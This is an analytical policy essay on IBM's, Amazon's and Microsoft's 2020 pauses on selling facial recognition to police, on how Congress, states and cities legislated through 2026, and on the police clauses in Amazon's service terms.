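If Congress passed no law on facial recognition, IBM's exit would still stand because it never depended on Congress, and Microsoft would have to stay out of the police market indefinitely. Amazon could let police use Rekognition again on June 10, 2021, without breaking its promise, even with no federal law to replace its pause. Congress passed no such law, and Amazon went further than it had promised by extending the pause indefinitely in May 2021, as the ACLU (2021) reported.

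A weak law might require police to publish yearly reports and cities to post notices near cameras. Amazon had asked for both in its 2019 guidelines, so it would have had little reason to extend its pause beyond the year, and nothing in its statement would have stopped it from ending the pause early. Microsoft would have had a harder decision. It could accept the law as grounded in human rights and start selling to police under rules its critics thought worthless, or reject the law and turn away customers whom Congress had just allowed its competitors to serve. Smith's statement would have permitted either choice, because he gave no test that an outsider could apply.

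A strict law could also be narrow. The police reform bill then in Congress covered only some uses of facial recognition, such as on body camera footage. Smith had asked for a law to "govern this technology", and it is unclear whether rules for body cameras would have met that request if local police could still search mugshots freely.

A strong law might have required a court order for most searches, independent accuracy tests and a penalty for breaking the rules. Such a law would clearly have met Microsoft's condition, allowing the company to sell to police without obliging it to. Amazon's one-year pause would have continued but mattered much less, because the law would have bound police whichever vendor they used. If Congress had banned police from using facial recognition altogether, as some campaigners wanted, none of the three companies would have had a lawful police market to return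 to.

Microsoft's promise was the firmest of the three if Congress did nothing, but the vaguest if Congress passed a mild law. Microsoft was also the only one to make its sales to police depend on legislation. If it wanted those customers, it had a reason to want a law soon, even if that law wasn't strict.

### Whether "police" included federal agencies

Amazon and Microsoft did not make clear whether their pauses applied to federal agencies such as the FBI, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). This mattered because campaigners had objected for two years to Amazon's marketing of Rekognition to ICE, and federal agents were helping to police the protests. Amazon did not respond to questions about its announcement, according to Pisani and O'Brien (2020) in *Amazon bans police use of face recognition technology for a year*. It also declined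 to add to its blog post when ABC News asked about the criticism, as Thorbecke (2020) reported in *Advocacy groups call Amazon's 1-year ban on police use of facial recognition*.

On June 16, Representative Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, wrote to Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos. He was encouraged by the direction the company was taking, but he complained that its 102-word post raised more questions than it answered. Gomez (2020) listed what Amazon had failed to specify:

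- whether it would stop selling Rekognition to police departments during the year
- whether it would stop developing the software
- whether the pause covered federal agencies such as ICE and its parent, the Department of Homeland Security
- whether it applied to existing contracts
- whether Amazon would submit Rekognition to NIST for testing before police could use it again

He also worried about what Amazon would do if the year ended without a law.

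Gomez attached eleven older requests, which he said Amazon had largely ignored or answered badly. The oldest dated from July 2018, and he had made several more than once. He had asked how Amazon made sure customers obeyed its terms, whether it audited police use, and which law enforcement agencies it had supplied or approached. These requests mattered more once Amazon had a pause to enforce. BuzzFeed News asked all three companies which police departments, if any, had used their facial recognition, and all three refused to say.

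The week after Microsoft's pledge, the ACLU published emails between the company and the DEA, which made the question of federal agencies more awkward for Microsoft. The ACLU had obtained the emails, dated September 2017 to December 2018, by suing the DEA and the FBI for records on facial recognition.

In the first of them, a DEA official, apparently its chief technology officer, described a visit from Microsoft staff to discuss uses for the company's media software. Microsoft was deciding which services to move to Azure Government, its cloud for public agencies, and the official wanted a pilot project. In November 2017, DEA staff went to a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia, and saw demonstrations of translation, document transcription and facial recognition. A Microsoft employee then sent a summary that included finding similar faces and building a face database, and asked how to take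 "the next step on a prototype".

It is unclear how far Microsoft got in trying to sell facial recognition to the DEA. The DEA piloted the technology, according to the ACLU's *Emails Show Microsoft Tried to Sell Face Recognition System*, but BuzzFeed News could not tell from the same emails whether anyone had built a prototype. The ACLU concluded that the DEA had apparently not bought the product as of November 2018, partly because of criticism of the FBI's use of facial recognition.

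Smith published his first call for regulation in July 2018, warning of racial profiling and misidentification. In November 2018, a Microsoft employee was still asking the DEA for another meeting about Azure Government, including its facial recognition. This shows that Microsoft was willing to offer the technology to a federal drug agency while telling the public that the law had not caught up with it. It did not break any promise, because Smith had asked for rules but had not offered to stop selling until they existed.

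Microsoft's June 2020 pledge not to sell facial recognition to police departments did not clearly cover the DEA, because in ordinary American usage a "police department" is a city or county force. Microsoft did not immediately comment when BuzzFeed News asked about its federal work, and the ACLU said the company had refused to say whether it would sell to agencies like the DEA.

### What the companies gave up

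None of the three appears to have given up much revenue. IBM's facial recognition business lagged behind its competitors' and brought in no significant revenue, according to a CNBC report cited by The Express Tribune. IBM had once tested its software with the New York police, but WISH-TV reported that the Associated Press could not establish whether IBM still had police contracts.

Washington County, Amazon's best-known police customer, said in 2019 that it had spent about $700 to upload its first large batch of photographs and about $7 a month after that. At those rates, three years of service would have earned Amazon less than $1,000. A one-year pause therefore cost Amazon very little revenue from the county, though Amazon may have had other police customers and may have hoped for larger contracts later.

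Microsoft said it had no US police customers for facial recognition, and Smith presented the pledge as consistent with past policy, The Hill reported in *Microsoft will not sell facial recognition tech to police without federal law* (2020). Fortune (2020) reported that eighteen civil rights and activist groups criticized Microsoft at the end of June for seeking praise for giving up a technology from which it "never profited". The groups wrote that the company was still helping to run the New York police's Domain Awareness System, which they said was used to spy on people without warrants.

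The announcements are weaker evidence of principle because the companies gave up little, but they were still useful. Evan Selinger, a philosopher who studies facial recognition, told Consumer Reports that whatever IBM had sacrificed, its decision would put pressure on others to do better right away. Events over the next three days fit that prediction. Campaigners cited IBM when they challenged Microsoft, and Smith cited both IBM and Amazon when he made his pledge. It is harder to say whether IBM influenced Amazon, which did not explain its decision and was under heavy pressure anyway.

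### First reactions

Most civil liberties groups welcomed the announcements but asked the companies to go further. The ACLU (2020) was glad that Amazon was "finally recognizing the dangers", but said the threat would not disappear in a year and the pause should last until it was fully addressed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called Microsoft's pledge a good step and asked the company to make it permanent.

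Fight for the Future, which was campaigning for a national ban, was much harsher. In *Amazon and Microsoft facial recognition "moratorium" is a public relations stunt* (2020), the group's deputy director, Evan Greer, predicted that Amazon would spend the year making its software more accurate and then lobby for mild rules that let it profit. She took the company's offer to "help if requested" as a sign that it wanted its own lawyers to write the law. But she also saw the announcements as evidence that facial recognition was becoming politically toxic, and credited the protesters and organizers.

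Greer's complaint about accuracy points to a disagreement among the critics. If the main problem is that the software misidentifies Black people and women, then a year spent fixing it is worthwhile, and Gomez was right to ask for NIST tests before police could use Rekognition again. But if the main problem is that police can identify anyone they have a picture of, a more accurate product is more dangerous. The campaign's best-known numbers came from the audits, which supported only the first objection. A company could address that objection with better software, but the second called for limits on police.

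Buolamwini welcomed the promises as a beginning. "The first step is to press pause," she said in WOSU's *Amazon Halts Police Use Of Its Facial Recognition Technology* (2020). But she warned against relying on companies to regulate themselves, and repeated her call for a federal moratorium on all government use. Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports similarly said that "self-regulation by public shaming is not a long-term strategy". Shaming works only if a company has a public reputation to protect, and many firms that sold facial recognition to police were little known.

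Supporters of the technology also wanted a law. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation said that without consistent national rules, police would get a valuable tool later and communities would be less safe. Ángel Díaz of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute at New York University, agreed that Congress needed to act but wanted local communities to decide whether to allow the technology at all. Nearly everyone asked Congress for a law, but they disagreed about whether it should permit police use, forbid it or leave the choice to cities.

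Moments after announcing Microsoft's pledge, Smith warned that if all the responsible companies "cede this market to those that are not prepared to take a stand", the country and its Black citizens might be no better off. He had made much the same argument for a law in 2018, when he worried about a race to the bottom. The argument also applies against Microsoft's pledge, unless the pledge made a law more likely.

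The three companies had less of the market to give up than the warning implied. Clare Garvie of Georgetown University called Amazon's decision "an important symbolic step" that did little to change police use, because Amazon was not a major supplier. Many agencies already bought from NEC, Idemia, Motorola Solutions and other specialists. NEC and Clearview AI, a company focused on law enforcement customers, would not tell Consumer Reports what they planned to do.

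The Washington County Sheriff's Office ended its facial recognition program on the day of Amazon's announcement, citing the concerns of Amazon and local people, especially communities of color. It still described its policy as a responsible model for the country. It said it could have looked for another provider, but that stopping better matched the community's values. This is the clearest case of a pause changing what a law enforcement agency did, but it is unusual. Reporters and the ACLU had been watching the county for two years, and an agency that nobody was watching could have changed suppliers without having to explain itself.

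## What Congress, states and cities did, 2020 to 2026

CNN (2020) counted at least a dozen bills before Congress that dealt with facial recognition in some way when the companies made their announcements. Six and a half years later, Congress still had not passed a law limiting how police use the technology. The House twice passed a police reform bill with a few lines about facial recognition on police cameras, but the bill died in the Senate both times. States and cities did more, although several later loosened their rules or let them expire.

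### The main federal bills

Only the first bill in the table had a Republican among its lead sponsors. The last column gives a judgment on whether each bill, if enacted, would have met Microsoft's condition of a national law "grounded in human rights".

| Bill | Lead sponsors | Introduced | Furthest stage | Would it have met Microsoft's condition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial Recognition Technology Warrant Act | Coons, Lee | 2019 | Introduced | Possibly |
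| Justice in Policing Act, renamed the George Floyd Justice in Policing Act | Bass, Nadler, Booker, Harris | 2020, 2021 | Passed the House in both years | Probably not |
| Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act | Markey, Merkley, Jayapal, Pressley | 2020, 2021, 2023, 2026 | Introduced | Only on a literal reading |
| Facial Recognition Act | Lieu, Clarke, Gomez | 2022, 2023, 2025 | In committee | Yes |
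| Realigning Mobile Phone Biometrics for American Privacy Protection Act | Thompson | 2026 | Introduced | No |
| ICE Out of My Face Act | Markey, Merkley, Wyden, Jayapal | 2026 | Introduced | No |

Before June 2020, limits on facial recognition had some support in both parties. The House Oversight Committee held three hearings on the technology between May 2019 and January 2020, and Jim Jordan of Ohio, one of the most conservative Republicans in the House, sided with the Democrats who wanted limits. In November 2019 Senators Christopher Coons, a Democrat, and Mike Lee, a Republican, introduced the Facial Recognition Technology Warrant Act. Police would have needed a court order to use the technology for surveillance, for at most 30 days at a time, and judges would have reported the orders so that Congress could see the numbers, according to The Hill's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill restricting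 police use of facial recognition tech*. The bill covered following people with cameras, so an officer could still have searched mugshots for a face from a surveillance still without an order.

Democrats introduced the Justice in Policing Act on June 8, 2020, the day IBM announced its exit. The bill required officers to wear body cameras and banned live facial recognition on them. Police could run facial recognition on recorded footage if they got a warrant naming the precise recording, according to Nextgov's *Policing Reform Bill Would Prohibit Embedding Facial Recognition in Body Cameras* (2020).

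The bill became stricter as it moved through Congress. The version in the House Judiciary Committee's *George Floyd Justice in Policing Act of 2020* (2020) removed the warrant exception for federal officers and barred any facial recognition on footage from their body and car cameras, but it banned only "real time" facial recognition software in the cameras. The text the House passed in 2021, U.S. Congress' *HR 1280*, removed the words "real time" and so banned all facial recognition software in the cameras.

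Both versions restricted state and local police much less. They required departments that took a certain federal grant to spend at least 5% of it on body cameras and related policies, and barred them from spending that share on facial recognition. A city detective could still have used facial recognition to search a gallery of mugshots.

The House passed the bill by 236 votes to 181 on June 25, 2020. The Republican-controlled Senate put it on its calendar, the last action recorded in Legilist's *George Floyd Justice in Policing Act of 2020* (2020). The House passed it again by 220 to 212 in March 2021, with 199 cosponsors, all Democrats, according to ProPublica's *George Floyd Justice in Policing Act of 2021* (2021). The bill reached the Senate six days later and got no further.

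The Moratorium Act was much broader. Senator Ed Markey, one of the members of Congress whom Rekognition had falsely matched in the ACLU's test, introduced it with three colleagues on the day of the first House vote. It would have barred federal agencies from using facial recognition until Congress passed a law allowing it. It would also have made evidence from illegal searches inadmissible in court and let people sue over those searches. State and local governments would have lost federal grant money unless they adopted their own moratoriums. Senators Bernie Sanders, Elizabeth Warren and Ron Wyden signed on within a month (Sen. Edward Markey, 2020).

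That bill failed to advance, and its sponsors reintroduced it in 2021, according to Biometric Update's *US federal lawmakers reintroduce biometric surveillance moratorium*. The same core group introduced it a third time in March 2023, according to Rep. Pramila Jayapal's *Jayapal, Markey Lead Colleagues on Legislation* (2023). They introduced it a fourth time in September 2026.

The 2026 version of the federal moratorium bill widens the definition of facial recognition to expressly include matching someone to a list. It still bars federal agencies from using the results of anyone else's system, so an agent could not ask a city police department or a private company to run the search instead. Biometric Update's *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* reported that the bill had not moved beyond introduction.

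The Facial Recognition Act, which Representative Ted Lieu of California introduced in September 2022, would have let police keep using the technology under tight rules. Jimmy Gomez, one of the cosponsors, had sent Amazon's chief executive the list of questions about its pause. Police would have needed a warrant showing probable cause that someone had committed a violent felony, and a match alone could not have justified an arrest, MeriTalk reported. The bill would also have banned its use for immigration enforcement, at protests, and with body cameras or live video, according to *Representative Lieu Introduces Bill to Limit Law Enforcement Face Surveillance* (2022) from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group.

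Lieu's bill would have barred the search that led to Robert Williams's wrongful arrest, because the police were looking for a man who had stolen watches from a shop, which is not a violent felony.

The 2022 bill expired with that Congress in January 2023 (BillTrack50, *Facial Recognition Act of 2022*, 2022). Lieu and five other Democrats introduced a new version in October 2023 (Rep. Marc Veasey, *Reps. Veasey, Lieu, Jackson Lee, Clarke, Gomez, and Ivey Introduce Bill*, 2023). This version would also have made police remove certain arrest photographs from their galleries (BillTrack50, *Facial Recognition Act of 2023*, 2023). It expired in January 2025. A third version went to the House Judiciary Committee on July 23, 2025, and is listed as pending there (LegiScan, *Facial Recognition Act of 2025*, 2025).

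By 2026 Democrats were writing bills about immigration agents, who had begun scanning faces in the street with a phone app called Mobile Fortify. In January Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, proposed limiting such apps to airports, border crossings and other ports of entry, and making the Department of Homeland Security destroy the data it had taken from US citizens. According to Biometric Update's *Lawmakers move to rein in ICE's use of mobile facial recognition*, the bill was likely to get few if any Republican votes and would probably not leave committee. In February Markey and others introduced the ICE Out of My Face Act, which would end all use of facial recognition by ICE and its sister agency at the border, Customs and Border Protection (CBP). It would also make them delete the data they had collected, according to Biometric Update's *Senate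 Democrats seek to bar ICE, CBP from using facial recognition tech*.

### Which bills would have met Microsoft's condition

The judgments in the table are based mainly on what Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked for in 2018: independent testing, human review of matches, and a court order before police followed someone through public places.

The Facial Recognition Act would have met the condition on almost any reading. It covered ordinary gallery searches as well as live surveillance and required police to get a judge's approval before a search. EPIC wrote that it set requirements for transparency and reliability. The bill was stricter than anything Microsoft is known to have supported, and it would have left police with far fewer lawful reasons to buy facial recognition.

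The Coons–Lee bill was closer to what Microsoft wanted, because its main rule nearly matched Smith's proposal on tracking people. But it covered only surveillance, and Smith had asked for a law governing the technology as a whole. The George Floyd Justice in Policing Act is an even more doubtful candidate, because it barely touched local police searches. The two immigration bills are not serious candidates, because they would not have restricted police departments.

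Read literally, the Moratorium Act might have met Microsoft's terms for ending its pause, because it would have been a national law and its sponsors based it on civil rights. Microsoft would then have been free to sell facial recognition to police just as Congress told federal agencies to stop using it and pressed everyone else to do the same. Only departments in places willing to give up the grant money could have bought it. Selling to them would have looked absurd, and I doubt anyone at Microsoft would have tried.

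Neither the Moratorium Act nor the Facial Recognition Act would have directly restricted city police. The 2026 Moratorium Act makes states and cities ineligible for one large federal police grant, the Edward Byrne Memorial Justice Assistance Grant, unless they adopt similar rules. Rep. Ted Lieu's *Facial Recognition Act of 2022* opens with its own section on ineligibility for funds. The sponsors probably chose this method because the Constitution limits how far Congress can give orders to state and local officials. A police department that could do without the grant could have ignored either law, and Microsoft did not indicate whether such a law would meet the terms of its pledge.

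The 2026 Moratorium Act also shows how Microsoft could have written a clearer condition. Like the company's pledge, the bill sets up a pause that ends when Congress passes a law, but it lists what that law must contain, so an outsider could check whether a new law ended the pause. The law would have to specify who may use the technology, which kind, and for what purposes. It would also have to include rules for keeping and sharing data, protections for due process and free speech, a means of enforcement, and minimum accuracy standards measured separately by gender, skin color and age.

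### Why Congress passed nothing

The only facial recognition limits that reached a floor vote in Congress were part of a much larger bill, the George Floyd Justice in Policing Act, which failed. The bill would also have banned chokeholds by federal officers and ended qualified immunity, the legal doctrine that shields police from many lawsuits. Senate Democrats blocked a weaker Republican police bill in June 2020, and talks between Senators Cory Booker and Tim Scott and Representative Karen Bass collapsed in September 2021. The dispute does not seem to have been about facial recognition. The summary in House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *Justice in Policing Act* covers the bill's main provisions, including its body camera rules, but does not mention facial recognition.

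So the package explains why one set of limits failed. It doesn't explain why Congress never voted on the others, which stood alone.

One explanation is that supporters of a law disagreed about what it should do. In Rep. Pramila Jayapal's press release *Jayapal and Lawmakers Introduce Bicameral Legislation* (2021), Evan Greer of Fight for the Future compared facial recognition to nuclear weapons and said "it can't be effectively regulated". In the same release, Senator Jeff Merkley, a sponsor of the bill, wanted a moratorium only until the technology was "ready for primetime", and Wyden wanted it paused until there was proof that police could use it safely. The companies and the industry's supporters wanted police to keep using the technology under rules.

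The split was real, but I would not put much weight on it. Representative Yvette Clarke of New York sponsored both the Moratorium Act in 2020 and the Facial Recognition Act in 2022, so at least some members were willing to accept either approach. No committee voted on either bill, so the two camps never deadlocked in committee.

Party control matters more, though it does not explain the whole period. Democrats held the House, the Senate and the presidency from January 2021 to January 2023. Overcoming a Senate filibuster would still have taken 60 votes, including at least ten Republicans. But the House could have passed a stand-alone bill without Republican votes, and it did not vote on one in those two years. Robert Williams testified at a House Judiciary subcommittee hearing in July 2021. Lieu's bill came more than a year later, about three months before that Congress ended. It seems more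 likely that a busy majority never made the issue a priority than that opponents obstructed it. After Republicans took the House in 2023, and then the Senate and the presidency in 2025, a bill with only Democratic sponsors had almost no chance.

Laperruque (2022), writing when Lieu's bill was new, argued that Congress agreed facial recognition needed limits but hadn't acted. The hearings of 2019 and 2020 support his claim that members agreed. The sponsor lists suggest the agreement was weaker, since sponsoring a bill, unlike complaining at a hearing, requires members to choose a rule and defend it to their local police.

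The protests faded as well, and their effect is hard to separate from everything else. In the summer of 2020 activists were "cautiously optimistic" that a meaningful law could pass that year, according to Morning Consult's *Congress Once Again Takes Up Facial Recognition Reform*. The sponsors' arguments roughly show how attention shifted. In 2020 and 2021 they talked about Black men whom police had wrongly arrested. By 2026 Markey was talking about ICE and about protesters whom the government might be tracking. The later concern is at least as serious, but it is about federal agents rather than the local police departments the companies had promised not to supply, and it divides the parties more sharply.

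### What the lobbying records show

Amazon and Microsoft had the money to lobby for the facial recognition law they said they wanted. CNN reported that Amazon spent nearly $17 million on federal lobbying in 2019 and Microsoft about $10 million. Very little in the public record connects that spending to any particular facial recognition bill.

Lobbyists in Washington must file quarterly reports listing the issues and bills they worked on, but not which side they took. Amazon's report of October 20, 2021, filed as U.S. Senate's *Lobbying Report* (2021), lists facial recognition in one long entry with encryption, price gouging, counterfeit goods and cloud computing. That entry names a privacy framework and seven bills, on subjects such as product safety and data protection, but not the Moratorium Act, which was then four months old. A separate entry on civil rights lists the George Floyd Justice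 in Policing Act beside bills on gay rights and cannabis. The report therefore shows that Amazon talked to Congress about facial recognition and the police bill, but not whether it supported the bill, opposed it, or asked about a part unrelated to cameras.

Amazon seems to have been more concerned with antitrust law than with facial recognition. From 2019 on, the bill its lobbyists reported most often was an antitrust bill, the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, which appears in 41 filings, according to Tech Oversight's *Amazon's DC Influence Operation* (2023). Tech Oversight campaigns against the big technology companies, but its count of filings is easy to check. Antitrust law threatened Amazon's whole business, while its best-known police customer for facial recognition had paid it a few dollars a month.

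IBM took the clearest position on a bill. Fortune (2020) reported that the letter from IBM's chief executive applauded the House for introducing police reform legislation, and the House Judiciary Committee Democrats list IBM among the bill's supporters. Amazon and Microsoft are not on that list, though the committee also published a longer list. IBM had little to lose by supporting the bill, because it was leaving the business that the camera rules would have restricted.

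Microsoft and IBM also asked the incoming president, Joe Biden, for federal rules in late 2020, according to Biometric Update's *Federal facial recognition regulation watch is on*. The article cites a count by *Wired*, which found that mentions of facial recognition in lobbying filings more than quadrupled from 2018 to 2019 and were still rising in 2020. Retailers, chip makers, cruise lines and critics of the technology also lobbied, so the rise can't be attributed to three companies alone. Biometric Update reported that even Clearview AI, which is closely identified with police searches, spent only $120,000 on lobbying in 2021.

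Trade groups did some of the lobbying. Quartz profiled the groups it expected to fight a federal ban in 2020, and IBM, Amazon and Microsoft were all paying members of one of them, the IJIS Institute. In 2019 the institute and the International Association of Chiefs of Police had published a 25-page catalog of ways to use facial recognition, including body cameras that would alert an officer when a person resembled someone in a wanted-person database, a use the House voted to forbid for federal officers. The companies' membership is only weak evidence of what they wanted from Congress, because large companies belong to many associations and do not control what each one publishes.

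There is slightly more evidence of lobbying at the state and city level. Amazon spent $12,000 in 2019 lobbying against a proposed facial recognition law in Portland, Oregon, the first time it had lobbied the city, according to Biometric Update's summary of a OneZero report. This is the most direct evidence that any of the three companies opposed a specific measure, but it predates Amazon's pause. In Washington State, a Microsoft lobbyist reported working on "data privacy and facial recognition technology" in July 2020 (Washington Public Disclosure Commission, *Irene Plenefisch*, 2020), and an October filing contains the same entry (Washington Public Disclosure Commission, 2020). The state legislature was not in session in either month, so the lobbyist may have copied the entry from an earlier form.

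None of this shows that the companies worked against a federal law after June 2020, or that Amazon or Microsoft made much effort to get one. Microsoft had made its return to the police market conditional on such a law.

### Rules for federal agencies

The White House also issued rules, which applied only to federal agencies. In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies are run, told them to treat most law enforcement uses of facial recognition as a risk to people's rights. By that December, agencies had to assess the systems' likely effects, test them in realistic conditions, check for discrimination and keep a human involved in decisions, or stop using them. Senior officials could grant waivers.

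The Trump administration replaced this guidance in April 2025. The new memorandum kept testing, impact assessments and human oversight for what it called "high-impact" AI, dropped the separate duty to look for and reduce discrimination, and gave agencies another year to comply.

Neither memorandum could have met Microsoft's condition, because neither was a law and neither applied to police departments. They also had the same weakness as the companies' pauses, in that whoever made the rules could change them. The office that wrote the memoranda rewrote them within thirteen months.

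### The states that legislated

The first state law of the period came before the pauses, in March 2020, when Washington's governor signed the bill that Microsoft had backed. It took effect in July 2021. Agencies that want to use facial recognition must publish a report on how they will use it, train their staff, have their vendor open the software to independent testing, and have a person review any result before it affects someone's legal rights. Police need a warrant or court order to track people or identify them live, except in an emergency, but they don't need one for an ordinary search of mugshots.

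The Washington law closely follows Smith's 2018 proposals. Police in Seattle could comply with it and still run the kind of search that led to Williams's arrest, provided someone reviewed the result, as someone did in his case.

In December 2020, as part of a police reform law that followed the Floyd protests, Massachusetts began requiring police to get a court order for most facial recognition searches. The legislature had first voted for something close to a ban, but the governor refused to sign it. Officers may not run the software themselves and must send the photograph to the state police, the motor vehicle registry or the FBI. The order is easier to get than a search warrant, because police need only show that the result would be relevant to a criminal investigation. But the rule covers the everyday searches that Washington left out, and it creates a record of each one.

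Maine went further in June 2021 and became the first state to ban face surveillance statewide, according to EPIC. Public officials there may not use facial recognition, with a few exceptions. Police investigating a serious crime can ask the motor vehicle bureau or the FBI to run a search if they have probable cause. Vendors can sell almost no facial recognition to Maine police, so the law has roughly the same effect there as Amazon's and Microsoft's policies, but it covers every vendor.

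In 2021 Virginia's legislature voted unanimously to bar local police from using facial recognition unless the state specifically authorized it. A year later it replaced the ban with a list of permitted purposes, including identifying anyone whom police reasonably suspect of a crime. Under the 2022 law, the software must find the right person at least 98% of the time in NIST's tests, with little variation between demographic groups.

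Virginia's 98% requirement limits missed matches, not the false matches that put innocent people at risk, so it is less protective than it sounds. The requirement about variation between groups may help, depending on which type of error the state measures.

Like Virginia, California and New Orleans relaxed their restrictions. California's ban on facial recognition in police body cameras was written to last three years, SC Media reported, and it expired at the beginning of 2023 without a replacement. New Orleans banned police use in December 2020 and allowed it again for violent crimes in 2022. Unlike the companies, legislatures had to reverse themselves in public votes. They still did so about as readily as one might have expected of the companies, and for similar reasons: crime rose, police asked for the tool back, and the protests had ended.

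Later state laws mostly let police use the technology and restrict what they do with the results. In 2022, Alabama barred arrests based only on a match, and Colorado passed rules similar to Washington's. Montana began to require a warrant for many searches in 2023, and Maryland limited searches to serious crimes in 2024. By Laperruque's count, at the end of 2024, more than four years after the companies asked for a law, fifteen states had some limit on police use and 35 had none. The number with limits may be higher today, and any count depends on whether it includes narrow rules, such as those that cover only body cameras.

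Legislators were still proposing both kinds of law in 2026. An Illinois bill would bar police from using facial recognition or getting another agency or company to use it for them. The state's ACLU chapter supports the bill, pointing out that Illinois regulates how companies collect people's faces but not how police do. According to Biometric Update's *Illinois bill would bar police use of facial recognition, biometric surveillance*, retired police chief Tom Weitzel called the technology one of the most important investigative tools. *NJ lawmakers want safeguards for police use of AI, facial recognition software* (Janoski, 2026) reported in November that sponsors of a New Jersey bill on police use of AI want to find out how departments are using it before deciding on restrictions. That order is sensible, but it is also a sign that some states had learned little about their own police in six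 years.

### City bans and Milwaukee's moratorium

Cities acted earlier and were more willing to ban the technology outright. San Francisco, Oakland and Berkeley in California, and Cambridge and Springfield in Massachusetts, had adopted bans by the time of the pauses, according to the ACLU of Northern California. Boston adopted one two weeks after Microsoft's pledge. In September 2020, despite Amazon's lobbying, Portland banned city agencies from using facial recognition and banned private businesses from using it in places open to the public.

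A city ban usually binds only that city's employees, so county sheriffs, state police and federal agents can still use facial recognition inside the city limits.

Milwaukee's police department came under a moratorium only in 2026, the year it confirmed that it had been using facial recognition without a policy. A moratorium on police use covers every vendor's software, unlike the corporate pauses, but it depends on people finding out that police use the technology. The public did not know to object to the Milwaukee department's use, which continued throughout a period when two of the best-known vendors were refusing to supply such departments.

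### Whether legislators cited the pauses

The sponsors of the Moratorium Act wrote in Rep. Pramila Jayapal's *Jayapal Joins Colleagues In Introducing Bicameral Legislation* (2020) that the bill "follows recent pledges by leading technology companies" to pause sales. In the same release, a lawyer from New America's Open Technology Institute, a policy group, said three companies had stopped selling the technology to police in acknowledgment of its bias and civil rights problems. The group had already used the pauses to call for legislation in New America's *Companies Are Halting Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2020), published on the day of Microsoft's pledge.

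Amazon and Microsoft had hoped for rules that would let police use facial recognition. The first legislators to cite the companies' pauses wanted to stop government from using it, and they treated the pauses as evidence for their side. If even the vendors thought the technology too risky to sell to police, it was harder to argue that police should have it.

The effect did not last. When the sponsors reintroduced the bill in June 2021, a month after Amazon extended its pause, their announcement did not mention the pledges. By then they could cite three wrongful arrests, which made a stronger case for the bill.

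The pauses' influence on the states, if any, is harder to see. Washington passed its law before the pauses. Massachusetts, Virginia and Maine all acted within thirteen months after them, which is consistent with the companies having helped, but the Floyd protests happened at the same time and are a much more obvious cause. None of the state laws described here depends on a vendor's promise. If the pauses helped any of them pass, they probably did so by making restrictions seem less extreme, which would leave little trace in a statute.

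### State laws and a promise about a national one

IBM set no condition that a state law could meet when it left the market, and Amazon's statement mentioned only Congress. Whether a state law could end the pause matters for Microsoft, because its home state, Washington, had a facial recognition law in force by July 2021 that the company had supported.

On the plain wording, a state law could not end Microsoft's pause, because Smith asked for a "national" one. He did so ten weeks after Washington's governor had signed the state's law. If he had thought a good state law was enough, he could have offered to sell to police in Washington as soon as it took effect. Fifteen or even fifty state laws would not meet his condition either, although fifty good ones would protect people about as well as a national law.

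This meant that police in Washington state could buy facial recognition from any vendor willing to meet rules that Microsoft had helped to shape, but not from Microsoft. If the pledge was meant to keep the technology from police who had no adequate rules, it was no longer needed in that state, at least by Microsoft's standards. The company could have narrowed its pause to states without such a law. That would have given other legislatures a reason to pass one, if their police wanted Microsoft's product. But it would also have let Microsoft decide, state by state, which laws were good enough, and the weakest law it accepted would have become the standard for the rest.

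## How the pauses became contract terms, 2021 to 2026

Amazon's one-year pause was due to end on June 10, 2021, and Congress had passed no law to replace it. About a month earlier, MediaJustice, a racial justice group that campaigns on technology, wrote to Jeff Bezos and Andy Jassy asking them to ban police from Rekognition permanently. More than 40 organizations signed the letter, including the ACLU. They complained that police had used Amazon's other products against protesters during the pause. Los Angeles officers, for example, had used video from Ring, Amazon's home camera brand, to investigate people who protested against police violence. The organizers planned a week of action starting on June 7.

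On May 18 Amazon said it was extending the pause "until further notice", without saying why, as Dastin reported in *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021). MediaJustice claimed a victory, and the campaign may have helped, but it was only a week old and Amazon had other reasons for caution. A jury had convicted the officer who killed George Floyd the month before, and the press had reported several wrongful arrests that began with facial recognition. Resuming sales to police would have brought Amazon a lot of bad publicity and probably very little revenue.

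Campaigners immediately pointed out gaps in the extension. MediaJustice wanted a permanent ban that also covered federal agencies. The ACLU said the threats were "identical today" to those of a year earlier, and asked governments to end police use of facial recognition, whichever company supplied the software.

The extension made the pause longer but left less to hold Amazon to, because the open-ended version has neither a purpose nor an end date. The original pause had a purpose because Amazon said in June 2020 that it hoped for a law, and its end date forced Amazon to make a decision at a time everyone knew in advance.

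Still, the change probably helped the pause survive. The original pause would have expired unless Amazon extended it, but since May 2021 it has continued by default. To end it, someone at the company would have to propose letting police back in and take the blame.

### Two clauses about police in Amazon's terms

The AWS Service Terms contain the wording that binds customers. The version of May 11, 2026 covers police in two neighboring sections. Section 50.9.1 contains the pause, which covers the use of Rekognition's face comparison feature by "police departments" in connection with criminal investigations. It exempts searches that help identify or locate missing persons. The clause has the same wording in the version of August 8, 2025. AWS revised the terms again in August 2026, but the edit recorded on August 20 by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, concerned generative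 AI.

Section 50.8 sets conditions for any "Law Enforcement Agency" that uses the same feature in criminal investigations:

- A trained person must examine the evidence independently before the agency acts on an identification in a way that could affect someone's civil liberties.
- The agency must train the staff who use the software to make such decisions.
- It may not keep a particular person under sustained surveillance without an independent review, such as a court order, except in an emergency that threatens death or serious harm.
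- It must publicly disclose how it uses facial recognition and what safeguards it has.

Most of this resembles what Amazon asked lawmakers for in 2019, but section 50.8 leaves out the 99% threshold. Amazon had recommended that threshold itself and could have required it of every law enforcement customer on its own.

The two sections seem to conflict, because section 50.8 regulates uses that the other section forbids. AWS defines "Law Enforcement Agency" as a government body whose main purpose is "criminal investigation, apprehension and prosecution", but it does not define "police department". If the two terms meant the same thing, section 50.8 would apply to almost nothing during the pause except missing-person searches that are also criminal investigations, such as kidnappings.

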